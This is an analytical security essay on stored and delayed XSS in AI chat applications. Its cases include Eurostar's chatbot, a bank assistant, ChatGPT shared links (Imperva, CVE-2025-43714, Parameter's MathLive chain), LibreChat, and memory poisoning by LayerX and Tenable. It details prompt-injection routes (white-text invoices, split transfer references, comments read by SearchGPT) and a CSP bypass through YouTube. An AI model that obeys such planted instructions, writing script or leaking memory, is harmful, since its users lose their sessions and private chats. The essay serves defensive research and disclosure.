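The last flaw let the script run in another user's session. The application had no share button, but every conversation had its own address, and the server returned the conversation to any logged-in user who requested it. An attacker could plant the script in his own conversation and send the address to a doctor or an administrator. The link led to the real application, so it would not look suspicious. When the recipient opened it, the script would send their login cookie to the attacker, who could then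 use the platform as that person.

Security testers call this flaw an insecure direct object reference (IDOR). The usual concern is that an attacker can open other people's records. Here the victim opened the attacker's record, so an ownership check would have protected the victim by refusing access. Quarkslab also points out that the addresses were predictable, which made it easier to read other people's chats. Long random addresses would not have prevented the script's delivery, because the attacker already knew the address of his own conversation.

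Quarkslab reports using an account with few rights to take over an administrator's account, and with it the whole platform. It doesn't say whether the administrator who opened the link was an unsuspecting employee or someone helping with the test. The technical steps are well established either way, but the report is weaker evidence of how easily a real administrator would be tricked into opening the link.

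### A review panel that ran the changes

*The Hidden Risk of Corporate AI Models* (Hensitskyi, 2026) describes Securitum's test of an AI agent in a web application with a document editor. The agent could read the document and write suggestions to the "Proposed changes" panel. Hensitskyi put a script into the document as plain text, and the editor kept it as text. The agent then reproduced the script in the panel as markup, and the application saved it. When a browser displayed the panel, the script ran.

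The agent's output bypassed the application's existing sanitising, probably because the developers had applied it only to what users typed, as in DevikaAI. The agent could also edit markup already in the panel, including attributes that had kept a script from running, so a check made only when the application first saved a proposal would have missed a later change.

Hensitskyi's script loaded an external JavaScript library and sent a session identifier to a server that the tester controlled, which goes further than displaying a message. He writes in one place that the identifier was in the browser's local storage and in another that it was in cookies. The difference affects how to fix the application, because the HttpOnly setting protects only cookies.

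Live markup is particularly dangerous in a review panel because reviewers reasonably assume that they can safely inspect a change before accepting it. A script in the markup can run as soon as the panel opens, and rejecting the change afterwards does not undo what the script did. Reviewers also tend to have rights that authors lack, such as permission to publish. The script could use those rights to approve the change that contains it, or it could rewrite the panel to show only a harmless edit. Hensitskyi does not report trying either, but a script in a page can normally do both.

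Rendering the markup also hides the script from the reviewer. A browser shows nothing where it parses a script element, whereas a panel that displayed the source text would show [SCRIPT HERE] in the middle of a paragraph. Developers who want formatting, such as green insertions and red deletions, can have the application add it after making the proposed text safe. Discourse's moderation queue had the same weakness, since its staff also opened it to judge unapproved content.

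Hensitskyi calls the flaw stored XSS and refers to a victim, but the steps he lists need only one person, who fills the document, prompts the agent and opens the panel. The script could reach another user in two ways. A colleague might open the same panel, though Hensitskyi does not say who had access to it. An attacker might also persuade someone to paste or load a text with hidden instructions into their own editor, which he calls "a possible attack vector". This would be harder than the test, because Hensitskyi gave the agent a series of prompts, while the hidden instructions would have to produce the script without them as the agent also handled the user's own request.

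The test therefore proves that the agent could store working script and that the script could steal a session, but not that anyone except the tester would have run it. In an editor where authors and reviewers share a panel, another user would run it in the course of ordinary work.

### Eurostar's chatbot and its identifiers

The security firm Pen Test Partners published a report on Eurostar's customer chatbot on December 22, 2025, which Willing (2025) quotes at length in *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds*. Ross Donald, who ran the test, found that Eurostar had instructed the model to answer in HTML so that replies could link to help articles. The page displayed this HTML without sanitising it. Donald got the model to return HTML he chose. He used only harmless examples but says the same method could deliver malicious JavaScript.

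Donald got that control through the conversation history. The browser sent the whole conversation back to the server with each new message, but the server checked only the newest one. He could therefore rewrite earlier messages in his browser, and the model received them as trusted context. The ACTION AI Institute, a research group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, studied 20 chatbot plugins and found that eight of them, used by more than 1,500 websites, also did not verify the history. A forged history makes it easier to get a model to output markup, but the markup still appears in the forger's own chat.

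Donald's concern about other customers came from a different flaw. Eurostar gave every conversation and message a long identifier, but the server did not check that the identifiers it received were genuine and accepted values as simple as "1" or "hello". Donald wrote that this left "a clear path to a more serious stored or shared XSS", in which one user's payload appears in another's chat.

Nobody tested whether the payload could reach another user, so that attack was an inference. City AM's *Eurostar's new AI chatbot left customers exposed* quotes the firm's statement that "No attempt was made to access other users' conversations or personal data".

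"Clear path" is too strong. The attack would work only if the server saved replies under an identifier and returned them to anyone who supplied it, and if the victim's browser used the attacker's identifier. Accepting "hello" shows careless validation, but not that any of these conditions held. The server may not have loaded old messages from storage at all, since the browser sent the whole history every time. However, an attacker who can choose an identifier does not have to guess someone else's, so the length of genuine identifiers would have offered less protection than it seems to.

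Eurostar told City AM that the chatbot had no access to other systems, that no sensitive customer data was at risk, and that a customer login protected all data. This answers the concern that someone might persuade the model to reveal bookings, but it doesn't address XSS, which, as at Lenovo, does not depend on what the model can access. If the chat window shared an origin with the account pages, a script running in the window could have used a logged-in customer's session. Neither City AM nor Willing reports whether the window and the account pages shared an origin.

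Pen Test Partners' report took a long time to reach the right people at Eurostar. The firm sent it on June 11, 2025 and again a week later, and got no reply. After the firm contacted Eurostar's head of security through LinkedIn, Eurostar said it had no record of the report because it had changed its reporting system in the meantime. At one point, Eurostar also suggested that the testers were attempting blackmail. It fixed the flaws before publication, though Donald says he does not know whether it fixed every one completely.

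### Who can open a saved conversation

A saved payload can harm only users whose browsers can load it, so the rules on who may open a conversation determine which users it can reach. On every request, the server has to check that the logged-in user may open that particular conversation or message. The check is needed even when identifiers are hard to guess, as the medical chatbot showed.

Meta's AI chatbot also lacked this check, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation. The researcher Sandeep Hodkasia found that when he edited one of his own prompts, his browser sent an identifier for the message. By changing that identifier, he could retrieve other users' prompts and the replies to them. The flaw exposed private text and involved no script, but it makes Donald's suspicion about Eurostar, which he could not confirm, more reasonable.

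Delayed script is a greater risk when users can add messages to each other's conversations than when they can only read them. An attacker who can add messages can put the payload where the victim will come across it without clicking on anything unusual, instead of having to send the victim a link. A developer can check for both permissions by creating a conversation in one test account, then trying to open it and add to it from another.

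PortSwigger's *Cross-site scripting (stored)* warns that automated scanners cannot reliably determine whether a stored script is accessible to other users or only to the attacker, and advises developers to review the feature themselves. For example, a scanner can detect that the application saved the script, but not that a night-shift supervisor reads every tenth chat.

Ownership checks also don't protect people who have a legitimate reason to open another user's conversation. Quarkslab mentions an administrator reviewing flagged conversations as a possible victim. A correct check would let that administrator in, just as Lenovo's system correctly let its agents in. Access control reduces the number of people exposed to a payload, but those who remain often have the widest permissions, so the application still needs to display the reply safely.

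### Is self-XSS negligible or half of a chain?

Companies that pay outsiders for reporting flaws mostly refuse to pay for self-XSS. HackerOne's *Core Ineligible Findings*, a list from a firm that runs such programmes, rejects it "unless it can be used to attack a different account". The rule saves time because such reports often describe something no attacker could use. Google's *Do-it-yourself XSS* describes the extreme case, where someone pastes script into the browser's developer tools. Google does not consider this a flaw because no website could prevent it.

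That reasoning doesn't apply to a chatbot, because a site can't stop its users from typing script into their developer tools but can easily display a model's reply as text. Self-XSS in a chatbot is a defect in the site, even when it is harmless. Google's other advice, to list the steps an attacker would need to get at another user's data, applies better.

The developer mldangelo, who works on the open-source testing tool Promptfoo, applied this standard to Eurostar and concluded that most of the report did not describe vulnerabilities. In his view, a vulnerability requires an attacker to cross a security boundary and cause demonstrable harm. He considered the unsanitised HTML the clearest flaw but rated its severity low because Donald had shown only self-XSS. He said that evidence of a script running in another user's session or a support agent's console, for example, would have changed his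 mind. He and Donald agree on what would make the flaw serious but disagree on how much weight to give an unproven route to other users.

Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes how researchers got a script to run in their business bank's AI assistant within two minutes of first using it. Responding to a report in July 2026, the bank initially classed the flaw as "scoped only to your user". That was a fair description of the first test, but by then the researchers had also found ways for an outsider to supply the text that triggered the script.

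The simpler method used a PDF invoice with instructions in white text on a white page. When a customer uploaded the invoice and asked the assistant to add the payee, the reply included the payee's "name", which contained markup that ran a script. The script retrieved the customer's e-mail address from the bank's systems and sent it to an outside server. The researchers used only their own account, but companies receive invoices from strangers every day, so an attacker would not need an elaborate pretext.

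The researchers also hid a payload in the references of two one-cent bank transfers. References in the European payment system are short and cannot contain the angle brackets that HTML needs, so the researchers encoded the brackets and relied on the assistant to join the two parts and decode them. The payload could stay in the account until the customer asked about recent payments. This demonstration was less complete than the invoice one, because the researchers repeated some of the instructions in their own question to limit the number of odd transfers they sent. The bank accepted their report after further explanation and had fixed the flaw by July 15, two days after receiving the report.

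As with DeepSeek, the first test and the attack through a file differed only in the source of the text. This supports the view that self-XSS is half of an attack chain, at least in an assistant that reads material from outsiders.

The flaws in the three business applications differ in severity. At Quarkslab's client, dismissing the first finding would have been a serious mistake, because an attacker could have found the missing ownership check and used it to reach an administrator. In Securitum's test, the rating should depend on who opens the panel. If only the document's author can see it and the agent reads no outside content, the flaw is minor. If a manager reviews the changes, the flaw deserves a high rating even without a demonstration. Bugcrowd, another company that runs reward programmes, reserves its most severe XSS ratings for cases where a user with fewer rights can attack one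 with more.

The published evidence supports mldangelo's low rating for Eurostar, but the rating doesn't show that the route was closed. He notes that testing access to other users' chats would have been out of scope, so Donald could not have produced the proof that the strict standard requires. A reward programme can reasonably refuse to pay without that proof, but the application's owner can't use the lack of proof as an excuse, because its staff can look up where the chats are stored and who reads them.

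Microsoft (2025) says its security team mitigated more than 970 XSS cases between January 2024 and mid-2025, ranging from low-impact self-XSS to critical stored XSS that needed no click. A flaw's severity can also change after someone has rated it. If Eurostar had kept its unsafe chat window and later added a handover to human agents, it could have had the same problem as Lenovo without any change to the model.

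## Saved and shared ChatGPT conversations

ChatGPT users can publish a conversation and send the link to anyone. On the medical platform that Quarkslab tested, one user could open another's conversation only because the server failed to check who owned it. ChatGPT allows such access to shared conversations by design, so an ownership check can't protect the person who follows the link. The link also leads to OpenAI's real site, where that person may well be logged in. According to menow.fr's *ChatGPT : un lien piégé pouvait exposer des conversations privées*, checking the address helps people spot a fake login page but does not protect them from malicious content on the genuine site.

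Researchers have found three sets of flaws in how ChatGPT displayed saved or shared conversations, and OpenAI has since fixed them. In two cases, the researchers ran script in another account. In the other, they injected markup into the page, but public reports do not show that script ran.

### Script in an uploaded file

When someone uploads a file and asks about it, ChatGPT may quote the file and add a citation icon that opens the original. *XSS Marks the Spot*, from the security company Imperva, explains what happened when a user clicked the icon. Code in the chat page fetched the file, made a temporary document from it in the browser, and opened that document in a window. Such a document gets the origin of the page that made it, so any script in an uploaded web page would have the same access as ChatGPT's own code. The work was done when ChatGPT was still at chat.openai.com, before it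 moved to chatgpt.com.

On the researcher's first attempt, the file appeared on the screen, but ChatGPT's CSP blocked the script. The policy allowed scripts that carried a nonce, a string that a server should change for every request so that outsiders can't know it in advance. But ChatGPT's nonce never changed. The researcher found the same value with another account and a different IP address, and when they put it in a new file, the script ran.

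On its own, this attack was hard to use against anyone else, because the victim had to upload the attacker's file, ask something that made ChatGPT quote it, and then click the citation. Sharing a conversation in which the attacker had already done the first two steps would have left only the click to the victim, but it didn't work because ChatGPT gave an uploaded file only to the account that had uploaded it. Anyone else who clicked the citation got an error.

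The researcher got round this by using two further weaknesses. First, any account could download a reference file attached to a public GPT (a customised version of ChatGPT) if its request included the right identifiers. Second, the server accepted messages that a browser had labelled as the assistant's, along with citation details supplied by the browser. The researcher therefore wrote a message in the assistant's name, with a citation that fetched a file from a public GPT, and shared the conversation. In a test with another account, clicking any citation ran the script.

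By then the model had little to do with the attack. The script was in a file, and the assistant's message that pointed to it was forged, much like the chat history that Donald rewrote in his test of Eurostar's chatbot. Strictly speaking, this was stored XSS in a chat application rather than a payload in model output. The attack is still relevant to any application that, like DevikaAI, sanitises users' messages but not the assistant's, because here a user could write the assistant's messages too.

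OpenAI stopped making the temporary document and had the browser open the file's download address instead. That address presumably had a different origin, in which case script in the file could no longer access the user's ChatGPT session.

The researcher also found a second XSS flaw through the forged citation details. When a citation pointed to a website, ChatGPT copied the link's address from those details without checking it, so the researcher could supply script as the address, as Rehberger had done with his frame. Because the link opened in a new tab, the script ran only if the victim held down a key while clicking. The researcher therefore loaded the shared conversation invisibly on another website, over an instruction to hold the key and click. Browsers restrict cookies and storage in embedded pages, so the victim was in effect logged out inside the invisible frame. The researcher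 got around this by having the script move the whole window to a document with ChatGPT's origin.

OpenAI closed this flaw within a few hours by allowing only secure web addresses, e-mail addresses and telephone numbers in citation links.

### How a saved answer can differ from a live one

ChatGPT puts code and markup in code blocks, which should appear as text. According to Fast Feed's *CHATGPT*, an automated summary of a write-up about CVE-2025-43714, ChatGPT rendered tags inside a code block as markup when someone reopened the chat or opened it through a shared link. An answer that looked harmless when the model wrote it could therefore behave differently later.

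An application may use several pieces of code to display the same answer. While the model is still writing, the answer reaches the browser a few words at a time, and developers often write special code to display the unfinished sentences and code blocks. When the user comes back later, the application fetches the finished answer from its database and can build the page in one go, sometimes on the server. A public link may lead to yet another page, made for readers without an account. Each piece of code has to distinguish text from markup, and a developer who handles this correctly in one may still make a mistake in another.

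Several signs suggest that ChatGPT's pages differ in this way. Imperva's researcher found that a shared conversation arrived with a bundle of data for building the page, including the citation details. *Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026), a report from the security firm Parameter, describes a chat that lost its interactive graph when the firm exported it as a public link, although an attached HTML file survived. OpenAI also had to fix the reported flaw in two versions of ChatGPT's web page. Parameter's attack didn't work without the graph, so a shared copy can also be safer than the original.

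A test on a fresh answer therefore proves little about a saved one. If a tester asks a chatbot to put [SCRIPT HERE] in a code block and sees those characters as text, the tester still has to reload the chat and open the public link from a second account. Any exported file that shows the answer needs the same test, as does any staff page like the one at Lenovo.

A developer who fixes the code that displays live answers may see the problem disappear and close the report, while the history page still treats the same text as markup. Redesigning the history page could also create the problem years after the answers were saved, because unchanged text that was harmless under the old display code could run as a script under the new code.

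### Markup or script in CVE-2025-43714

According to the flaw's official CVE description, republished in the GCVE database (2025), ChatGPT displayed SVG images as part of the page until at least March 30, 2025, instead of showing their source text in a code block. This "enables HTML injection within most modern graphical web browsers". HTML injection lets an attacker add markup to a page. It becomes XSS only if the attacker can also get script to run.

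Press coverage nevertheless called the flaw stored XSS. The harms BeyondMachines listed are more modest than that label suggests, because none involves a script running in ChatGPT's origin and reading a user's chats. An attacker could draw a convincing message that linked to a malicious site, or flashing shapes that might harm people with photosensitive epilepsy. If the browser had a separate, unpatched flaw, an attacker could also include content that exploited it.

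The public evidence establishes stored HTML injection but doesn't demonstrate XSS. The injection was stored because the markup was in a saved conversation and appeared each time someone opened it. Fast Feed also mentions XSS and the theft of sensitive data, but its summary describes no script that ran. The write-up it summarises is titled "A Potential Phishing Vector via HTML Injection", which agrees with the CVE record.

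The confusion is understandable, because an SVG image can contain script. But the script may not run, which would leave an attacker with only visible markup. A sanitiser may remove script but leave shapes and links. Browsers also don't run script elements that a page inserts through certain functions, an obstacle that Parameter ran into later. ChatGPT already had a CSP when Imperva examined it, and that policy could have blocked script in an image.

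The record's other labels are not much help. CISA's assessment, dated May 19, 2025, the day of publication, lists the exploitation status as "none" and the technical impact as partial. The record also carries the catalogue number for command injection, in which an attacker alters a command that a program runs. That label is a poor fit for an image that a page displays as markup, and anyone who searched vulnerability records for XSS would probably miss this one.

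A flaw that only adds markup can still do harm, because readers of a shared chat may assume that an added warning or button comes from ChatGPT, particularly when the rest of the page is genuine. Permiso later relied on the same trust in its work on web summaries, in which ChatGPT's page made an outsider's links clickable.

BeyondMachines reported that OpenAI had disabled link sharing while a full fix was pending, and Fast Feed describes the flaw as patched. Disabling links was a sensible first step because it removed the easiest way to show the markup to someone else, but it would not have changed what users saw when they reopened their own chats. An attacker might still have inserted an SVG image into such a chat through a document the user asked ChatGPT to read, though neither account describes this.

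### A shared link that read private chats

On October 28, 2026, Parameter published Goyal's report on a much more serious flaw. An attacker could prepare an ordinary ChatGPT conversation, publish it and send someone the link. If the recipient was logged in, script ran under ChatGPT's origin in their session. The attack combined several components, each with a legitimate purpose.

The attack started with Preview, a feature that turns a block of HTML in a chat into a small working web page. Encoding the HTML as text would have stopped the page from running, so OpenAI instead displayed the page in a sandboxed frame with a different origin. Scripts in the frame could run, but they could not read the ChatGPT page around it. This sandbox held throughout the attack, according to The Hacker News' *A Shared ChatGPT Link Could Run Attacker Code in Your Session* (2026).

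The same conversation contained an interactive graph. To draw it, ChatGPT loaded MathLive, a JavaScript library for displaying and typing formulas, into its main page. Loading the library also installed a listener, code that waits for messages about MathLive's on-screen keyboard. Browsers let frames with different origins exchange messages even when they can't read each other's contents. This is safe only if the receiver checks who sent each message, but MathLive's listener accepted keyboard messages from any sender.

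Besides showing or hiding the keyboard, those messages could replace its layout, and a layout could contain HTML. The HTML Preview sent a new layout containing the attacker's markup and then had MathLive display the keyboard, at which point MathLive inserted the markup into the main ChatGPT page. A helper function that Parameter's researchers thought might sanitise the markup only marked it as trusted and passed it on unchanged. Discourse had made a similar mistake when it passed a model's raw output through a function that labelled it safe.

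At this point the researchers could inject HTML into the main page but could not yet run JavaScript, because the browser did not run script elements inserted this way. They therefore added a frame that carried its own small document. MathLive put the frame into the page without a sandbox, and the browser gave it ChatGPT's origin. Rehberger's frame in DeepSeek's chat had similarly inherited the origin of the page around it.

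ChatGPT's CSP was the remaining obstacle. It blocked script written directly into the frame, but it allowed the frame to load scripts from YouTube. A YouTube service responded to certain requests with a script that included part of the request, even when it rejected the request as invalid. The researchers could therefore place their own code in a YouTube response, and the CSP allowed the browser to run it because it came from an approved site.

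In Parameter's test, the script listed the victim's recent conversations, opened a chat the victim had never shared, and sent part of it to an outside server. It used the same interfaces that ChatGPT's page uses to fetch data, so it was not limited to what was on the screen. KIberblick's *ChatGPT* (2026), an article on a German site about AI for IT professionals, adds that the script read the session token. Goyal calls this essentially an account takeover and says the script could perform any action on behalf of the account. That is a reasonable conclusion given the script's access, although the actions he reports testing involved reading chats and sending data out.

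The HTML in the Preview was part of the assistant's reply, so this is a delayed script payload in the full sense. In the earlier cases, Lenovo and Quarkslab's client could have displayed replies as text, or sanitised them, and lost little. OpenAI, however, had built a feature to run HTML from the chat, so the user's safety depended on keeping that HTML away from the main page.

A filter on prompts would also have had trouble with this attack. A graph and a small web page are ordinary things to ask a model for, and web pages commonly send messages to other frames. Only the combination was dangerous, and seeing why required knowing how MathLive worked.

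### From a laboratory bug to one link

Parameter's first working version posed little threat because it used a ChatGPT app that the researchers controlled, which a victim would have had to connect or invoke first. They next put the payload in an HTML attachment, which ChatGPT opened in the same sandboxed Preview. But when they published the conversation, the graph disappeared. The attachment could still send its messages, but the main page no longer had a listener to receive them.

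The researchers solved this by putting a real graph and a later HTML Preview directly into one ordinary conversation, and the public copy kept both. An attacker could then send the link in an e-mail, a support ticket or a social media post, and the recipient did not have to install anything or join a workspace. Imperva's researcher had faced a similar problem, but with a private file that was missing from the shared copy rather than a graph.

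In the most stable version, the recipient opened the link and clicked ChatGPT's normal Preview button. The researchers later marked the HTML so that ChatGPT opened the Preview automatically, and the recipient then only had to open the link. They reproduced this version three times in a separate account, once after a full page reload. A dialog box appeared after about 4.5 seconds. The graph and the Preview loaded independently, so a message could presumably have arrived before MathLive was ready, which may be why the version with a click was more stable.

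Goyal mentions only the dialog box when describing the automatic runs, and doesn't make clear whether the researchers repeated the theft of a private chat without the click. This makes little practical difference, since the script would have the same access once it ran, but it explains why some accounts mention a click and others don't. A company that assessed only the first version might have given the flaw a lower rating because the victim had to press a button.

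### Which weakness mattered most

According to The Hacker News, Goyal and his colleagues traced the flaw to three design choices: MathLive let a message change its settings without checking the sender, the message could carry raw HTML, and the HTML could create an unsandboxed frame with ChatGPT's identity. In this view the YouTube step was a workaround, not a cause, because an untrusted Preview could still have pushed HTML into the main page if OpenAI had blocked only YouTube.

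KIberblick also counts three weaknesses, but it includes the overly permissive CSP and leaves out the HTML in the message. Parameter's list covers what let untrusted markup into the page, and fixing that would protect against other payloads too. KIberblick's list includes what let the markup run as script. If the CSP had not approved a site that would repeat an attacker's text as script, this attack would have stopped at HTML injection, as CVE-2025-43714 apparently did.

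Parameter's list is the better guide to a lasting repair, but the CSP failure deserves more attention than the word "workaround" suggests, because the policy was fairly strict. Willison (2026), in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, notes that ChatGPT blocked all inline scripts and allowed external ones from only a handful of sites. One of those sites, YouTube, was enough to get around the policy. OpenAI presumably allowed it to support videos, but the approval also covered a service that ChatGPT had no obvious need for.

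The flaw also shows that testing components one at a time can be misleading. Separate tests would have shown that the Preview could not read the main page and that the graph was ordinary. The attack required both in one conversation, and to find it, a reviewer would have had to ask where the isolated page could still send messages. Goyal says the research began with this question.

### The repair, the reward and the question of misuse

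OpenAI repaired the flaw in stages. The dates up to the report's publication come from KIberblick, and MathLive's release date comes from Infobae's *Un fallo de ChatGPT permitía acceder a conversaciones privadas* (2026).

| Date in October 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 | Parameter finds that a message to MathLive can put HTML into ChatGPT's main page |
| 18 | Parameter reports the flaw through OpenAI's reward programme |
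| 21 | OpenAI, having reproduced the attack, raises its severity from P2 to P1 |
| 22–23 | OpenAI repairs one version of the web page and changes the CSP to block part of the attack |
| 26 | Both versions of the page now block the attack, and OpenAI closes the report |
| 28 | Parameter publishes its account |
| 31 | MathLive releases version 0.111.2 with a safer default |

P1 is OpenAI's most serious category, according to The Hacker News. OpenAI completed the repair eight days after the report, while Lenovo took up to four weeks. The CSP change was a useful interim measure because it could stop the published form of the attack while OpenAI worked on the second version of the page, but it did not remove the cause. Anyone using the second version between October 23 and 26 may have had only partial protection.

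OpenAI paid Parameter $5,000. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, called this "a bit cheap for a vulnerability this serious". His complaint is fair, because the flaw exposed private conversations to the sender of a link and OpenAI itself had given it the highest severity rating.

No source reports an attack on real users. Infobae writes that Parameter found no evidence of misuse and used only accounts under its own control. KIberblick says that Parameter's report does not address whether anyone had exploited the flaw earlier, and menow.fr says that the report does not establish a campaign to steal users' data. These sources show only that no misuse is known. Parameter, as an outside firm, could not search OpenAI's records. OpenAI could have searched them for shared conversations that combined a graph with an HTML Preview that sent messages to the keyboard, but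 none of the sources says whether it did.

Users could have done little to protect themselves, apart from not opening links from strangers. Infobae advises readers to review the links they have shared, but menow.fr points out that this would not have prevented the attack. The victim's own chats were private, and the attack came from a conversation that someone else had shared. The victim only had to read it while logged in.

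### MathLive's open default

The missing check in MathLive was a deliberate and documented choice. Socket, a service that tracks software packages, reproduces the library's release notes, which record that a release after version 0.90.7 (March 2023) changed the default for keyboard messages from "same-origin" to "none". According to the notes, the new setting "provides no check or validation" between a page and its embedded frames. They also include instructions for restoring the "more secure" policy.

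MathLive's developers probably left out the sender check for convenience. A page may contain formulas in several frames with different origins, all needing the same keyboard, and without the check this works with no configuration. The risk is small in a school exercise where the site's owner writes every frame. It is serious when a frame holds HTML that a stranger had a model write, but the developers could hardly have planned for ChatGPT's Preview in 2023.

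Version 0.111.2 accepts keyboard messages only from its own origin unless a developer explicitly allows others. This restored a protection that the library had dropped more than three years earlier. The setting had existed all along, so OpenAI could have enabled the check at any time, but someone would have had to notice that a component for drawing graphs was listening for keyboard messages.

OpenAI's fix protected only ChatGPT's users. Other websites that used MathLive with its default settings still had the open listener, and Parameter's detailed report was public for three days before the new version came out. These sites would have been much harder to attack if they didn't also display untrusted content in a frame on the same page.

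MathLive also recently had a more conventional flaw. According to MathLive's *Mathfield Changelog* (2026), version 0.110.0, released on June 8, 2026, fixed an XSS vulnerability in how the library handled ordinary text inside formulas. The library copied special characters from that text into its HTML output without encoding them, so a formula could carry script into a page. The release notes advise upgrading in any application that renders untrusted LaTeX, the notation in which people and models usually write formulas.

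The changelog does not mention language models, and there is no evidence that this flaw affected ChatGPT. But a chat application that used MathLive to display a model's formulas could have been vulnerable to a delayed payload, because it would render the LaTeX in a saved answer again each time someone opened it. A developer who sanitised the answer's HTML before MathLive converted the formulas would have missed the markup that MathLive produced.

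### A tracker in a shared LibreChat conversation

A shared conversation can also harm its readers without running any script. LibreChat is an open-source application similar to ChatGPT that organisations can run themselves. NVD's *CVE-2025-66450 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes how an attacker could change the address of an icon while posting a question. LibreChat saved the address with the chat, and when another person opened the shared link, their browser fetched the icon from the attacker's chosen address.

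Such an icon works as a tracker. The attacker learns from the request when someone opens the chat, and normally also gets the reader's IP address and some details of the browser. The icon would not let the attacker read the reader's other conversations. NVD therefore describes the harm as a loss of privacy. LibreChat's developers fixed the flaw in version 0.8.1.

In Parameter's attack on ChatGPT, the reader's browser ran the attacker's code with the reader's access, while in LibreChat, according to the description, it only loaded an outside resource. The LibreChat content also came from a different source, a request field that the attacker changed, as Imperva's researcher had done with citation details. The model did not have to write anything, so sanitising its answers would have left the tracker in place.

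The labels on this flaw again make it sound more serious than the description does. GCVE categorizes it as basic XSS, and the record's title uses "PXSS", meaning persistent, or stored, XSS. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66450* (2025), published on December 11, gives it a severity of 8.6 out of 10. That would suit a flaw that let an attacker take over accounts, but it looks high for one that reveals who opened a link. GCVE records that a proof of concept exists. The description mentions "malicious code" stored in the chat, so the flaw may also have allowed script, but the only consequence it describes is the tracker.

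## Instructions stored in memory that act in a later session

When an attacker plants an instruction in an assistant's memory, the model writes the harmful output anew each time a later request retrieves that instruction. This may happen weeks later, in reply to an innocent question. In the Lenovo case and the shared ChatGPT conversations, by contrast, the payloads were already in the saved record when the victim opened it.

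### From a stored sentence to a later answer

Suppose the online shop gives its staff an assistant that remembers their preferences. An employee asks it to summarise a supplier's web page. The page contains an instruction to remember that this employee wants a certain script at the end of every ticket summary, and it describes the script in ordinary English. Three things must happen before that script reaches a page.

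1. The application writes the instruction to memory. In some assistants the model does this itself by calling a memory function. In others, a separate program reads the conversation afterwards and decides what to keep.
2. The application retrieves the instruction in a later session. Some systems put every stored memory into the model's prompt, while others look for entries that resemble the new request.
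3. The model complies. It takes the instruction for the employee's own preference and writes a summary that ends in [SCRIPT HERE].

Attackers can also plant instructions in a document collection. Many companies have their models look up passages in such a collection before answering, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). An attacker who gets a document into the collection does not have to get the model to save anything to memory, because the indexing program stores the text. The document can also affect everyone who uses the collection, whereas a personal memory usually affects one account.

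*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured the three steps separately on six models, using documents written to plant a false memory about the user. When models managed their own memory, GPT-5.5 stored false preferences and beliefs in 99.8% of tests and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 64.2%. Claude stored only 6.5% of the memories meant to change an agent's actions.

Whether the false memory was retrieved depended mainly on the subject of the request. A separate model that selected memories picked it for at least 90% of related requests and at most 18% of unrelated ones. Once the memory was in the prompt, the models acted on it in 42% to 89% of related tests. An attacker would therefore choose a subject that comes up often, such as ticket summaries in a support department.

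The researchers also tried some of their successful attacks on public websites. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi in 22. These figures cover only the first step, and they probably overstate the general risk because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked.

### LayerX's forged request

In October 2025 the browser security company LayerX announced "Tainted Memories", an attack on ChatGPT's memory that did not rely on the model to save anything. It used cross-site request forgery (CSRF), in which a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in. The browser attaches the login cookie, so the site treats the request as the visitor's own. The same-origin policy does not prevent this, because an attacker can change a setting without reading the reply.

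According to LayerX, when a ChatGPT user clicked a malicious link, the page it opened sent a request that wrote hidden instructions to the user's ChatGPT memory. The memory belongs to the account, so the instructions would follow the user to other browsers and devices. Someone who clicked the link at home could receive answers at work that the instructions had altered.

In one example the company showed, a user asked ChatGPT for some code, and it wrote a script that would also fetch more code from an outside server. ChatGPT added a mild warning that was easy to overlook. The model followed a stored instruction, but the harmful code would run only if the user, or a tool acting for the user, ran the script. The example is not XSS because the code did not run in ChatGPT's page.

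LayerX claimed much more, including control of the user's account, browser and other systems. According to The Hacker News' *New ChatGPT Atlas Browser* (2025), it told the press that ordinary prompts could trigger "code fetches, privilege escalations, or data exfiltration without tripping meaningful safeguards". The published example supports only the code fetch. LayerX is also more cautious about safeguards in its own account, where it says that ChatGPT might block some attempts.

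The forged request is harder to assess because LayerX withheld the technical details. That was responsible while the flaw might still be open, but outsiders have to trust LayerX about the most important step. The company reported the flaw to OpenAI and does not say whether OpenAI has fixed it.

The company's warning about Atlas, OpenAI's browser, concerns how easily a user might reach the malicious page. In the company's test, Atlas let through 97 of 103 malicious pages, about twice the proportion that Microsoft's Edge did. The claim that Atlas users are "up to 90% more vulnerable" is misleading because it seems to compare the numbers of pages the browsers blocked. Neither figure comes from a test of the forged request.

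### Tenable's leak in every reply

Tenable's *HackedGPT* (November 5, 2025) describes in more detail a different attack on the same memory. When ChatGPT opened a web page for a user, a second model called SearchGPT read it. SearchGPT could not see the user's memories or conversations, which should have limited what an attacker could steal through a malicious page.

Tenable got around this separation by having one model write instructions for the other. Its researchers hid an instruction in a comment under a blog post. SearchGPT followed it and ended its summary with a new instruction, which ChatGPT then read as part of its own conversation. This could make ChatGPT update its memory, although the user would see the notice "Memory updated".

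According to the new memory, the user wanted every response to send out private information. ChatGPT added stored memories to its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation, so the memory took effect even if the user did not mention the blog again. From then on, each reply contained images whose addresses carried the information to the attacker.

To prevent this, OpenAI's server checked whether an address was safe before ChatGPT's page loaded an image or displayed a link. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025) explains that the server always accepted addresses at bing.com, including the links in Bing's search results, which redirect to other sites. The researchers could not change these links to carry data, so they had Bing index one page for each letter of the alphabet. ChatGPT then spelled out the private text by loading one image per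 letter.

No script ran in this attack either, but it is closer to a delayed script payload than the code from LayerX is, because the browser acted automatically on markup that the model had just written. The attack also shows that a stored instruction can depend on how the page displays the model's output. If ChatGPT's page had not loaded the images, the instruction would have stayed in memory but the leak would have failed.

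Tenable demonstrated the memory attack on GPT-4o. It shows GPT-5 results for its other three demonstrations but not for this one, so its general statement that GPT-5 has the vulnerabilities is weaker evidence for this attack than for the others.

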